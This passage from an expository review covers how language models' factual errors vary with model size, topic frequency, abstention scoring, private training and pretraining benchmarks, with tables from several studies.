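where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The formula explains 60% of the variation across 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone accounts for 42 percentage points of this, and topic frequency adds 18. These are the scores that the formula gives for three sizes of model:

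| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

A model has one average loss on a given text, but its score in this table varies with how common the topic is. Scores on the most common and rarest topics differ at least threefold for the two smaller models and more than twofold for the largest. The largest model does no better on the rarest topic than the 70-billion-parameter model does on a topic with 10,000 works. Someone who wants to know how often a model will be wrong about rural schools therefore has to test it on that subject or a similarly obscure one.

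The works that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base version. Larger models seem to recall more of the less-cited literature. This fits the pattern in Sathyanarayanan and Xu's experiment, where quantisation removed little-known facts first.

Smith and colleagues found that scores correlated positively with topic frequency in 37 of 38 models, with a median correlation of 0.55. Their most striking example is much weaker evidence that models do better on more common topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. By the dense-model formula, reaching 0.90 on school dropout would take tens of trillions of parameters. But across all 24 topics, this model's scores had almost no correlation with topic frequency (0.02), and each topic's score is based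 on only about ten references.

Another drawback of using size in place of loss is that the formula leaves 40% of the variation unexplained. Models with the same number of parameters but different training differed in quality by up to 0.23. Llama models did better than their size predicted, while Gemma and Qwen models did worse. Losses on a common text might explain part of these differences, but nobody has measured them for these models.

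The quality score also gives partial credit to a real paper with a wrong year, so it is not an error rate. SourceVerify fully confirmed 72% of the references from the 405-billion-parameter Llama base model and 30% of those from the 8-billion-parameter version. It could not confirm 13% of the larger model's references and 42% of the smaller model's. The prompt asked for a list without commentary, and the models supplied 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested. The experiment therefore measures recall when a model has little opportunity to abstain.

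### Similar accuracy, three times the errors

When models may abstain, two models with similar accuracy can give very different numbers of false answers. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
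| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 54% | 76% |
| Right minus wrong, in percentage points | −4 | −51 |

The o4-mini model was slightly more accurate, with two more right answers per 100 questions, but it gave almost three times as many false answers.

Kalai and colleagues blame factual errors in fine-tuned models on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so over thousands of questions a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure. Developers who aim for high scores therefore train their models to guess.

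Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers more heavily than abstentions. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). Without a penalty, any guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with three points, only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests with penalties will have little effect as long as the most widely used tests still reward guessing.

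The comparison on SimpleQA does not prove that benchmarks caused o4-mini to guess so often, since the two models differ in many other ways.

### Results from a test that penalises wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, the test by Jackson and colleagues, subtracts one point for each wrong answer and none for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists it as one of nine tests in the company's main index of model capability, so a widely read ranking penalises guessing.

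Different models have led on accuracy and on hallucination rate. Hallucination rate again means wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not fully correct. The table's first row comes from Jackson and colleagues, and Artificial Analysis published the later results.

| Date | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
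| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

The last row uses version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. In April, bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) gave GPT-5.5's hallucination rate as 86%. With 57% of questions answered correctly, this means about 37 wrong answers per 100.

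On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon first for net score (right minus wrong answers per 100 questions), with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 third, with 46. Combined with the other published figures, these scores show that Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68 of 100 questions and wrong on about 22, while Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59 and wrong on about 5. Gemini 4 Argon had a very low hallucination rate but did not reach the top three for net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

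### Whether size predicts false answers

Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were clearly more accurate on AA-Omniscience but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less often. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly, but its low hallucination rate means that it answered about 22% incorrectly, compared with 49% for GPT-5.

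Kalai and colleagues suggest why a small model can do well at declining questions it would get wrong. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with some ability has to estimate whether its answer is good enough. This estimate takes much less computation than answering correctly, so training a model to abstain can matter more than its size.

On other tests, larger models make fewer errors of some kinds. *KGHaluBench* separates answers in which a model fails to recognise the person or thing it was asked about from answers with wrong details. Recognition errors fell from 54.75% in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 11.91% in larger commercial models, while detail errors fell by only about 25%. The commercial models also had different training after pretraining, so size may not explain the whole improvement.

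*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found a similar split in requests for computer code. When a request was theoretically impossible, models with at most 7 billion parameters went along with it 84% of the time, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. When a request mentioned a plausible but nonexistent entity, such as a software package, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%, and the correlation with size was not statistically significant. The two gpt-oss models, which differ mainly in size, both had an overall rate of 46%.

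A larger model can more easily detect that a request makes no sense, but a plausible invented name has few signs that it is invented. Lower pretraining loss would probably also help more with nonsensical requests than with plausible invented names, though neither study measured this effect.

### Fluent text from privately trained models

A model fine-tuned on sensitive text, such as medical notes, may later repeat someone's private details. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting how much any single training example can affect the model. The training algorithm caps the size of each example's contribution and adds random noise. Lower values of a parameter called ε give stronger privacy.

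In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science, all of them absent from the model's original training data. The fine-tuned models then wrote articles from the titles alone, and a program measured the share of their claims that the real articles supported, as in FActScore.

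| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ramesh and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the generated science articles. The privately trained model (ε = 16) often wrote text with lower perplexity than the ordinary model did, but a smaller share of its claims was supported. Low perplexity also did not predict a high factuality score across individual texts.

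The result shows that readers can't take a generated article's low perplexity as a sign that the article is true. Because this perplexity was measured on the models' own writing, lower loss on reference text could still predict fewer errors.

In the study's one observation about loss on reference text, the training loss fell during private training with ε = 8, but the score on AI articles did not improve. It went from 32.9% before fine-tuning to 31.6% after, a small drop that may be chance. AI articles made up only 0.6% of the training articles, so the model could lower its average loss by learning from the rest.

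Private training seems to have raised the error rate mainly by reducing recall rather than by adding falsehoods. The ordinary model averaged 11.1 claims per AI article, and the model with ε = 8 averaged 10.2. Multiplying these by the scores gives about 4.2 supported claims for the ordinary model and 3.2 for the private one, and roughly 7 unsupported claims for each.

### How one developer tracks factual knowledge

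Some developers now measure factual knowledge separately during pretraining. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian technology company Yandex, describes a mixture-of-experts model trained on 17.5 trillion tokens. To choose the data, architecture and training settings, Yandex trained each candidate version from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. Loss on held-out text from the training distribution poorly predicted how these choices ranked on benchmarks. This finding covers mathematics and programming as well as facts, so it does not show how badly loss predicts factual recall alone.

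Yandex therefore built two sets of factual questions in Russian. WikiWebFacts has short questions from encyclopedia articles and web searches, such as which city gave the jalapeño pepper its name. These questions are easy enough that small models and early checkpoints show progress on them. For larger models, Yandex relies mainly on HardMultiQA, whose topics come from requests to its chatbot. It also includes requests for lists and for corrections to faulty passages, and its scoring can separate abstentions from wrong answers.

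For both sets, a base model receives five example questions with answers and then generates its replies by greedy decoding. A language model grades the replies. The table shows accuracy on these sets and on TriviaQA.

| Base model | Total parameters (billions) | WikiWebFacts | HardMultiQA | TriviaQA (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation | 80 | 86.5% | 67.9% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 120 | 72.8% | 54.5% | 89.8% |
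| Alice AI LLM (2025) | 235 | 86.2% | 65.9% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 83.2% | 65.4% | 89.4% |

The smallest of these four models is the best on both Russian sets and the worst on the English one. Its advantage in Russian is not surprising, because Yandex selected the model's training data partly for Russian-speaking users and designed the Russian tests for them. A single loss value per model could not rank the four correctly in both languages, whatever text was used to measure it.
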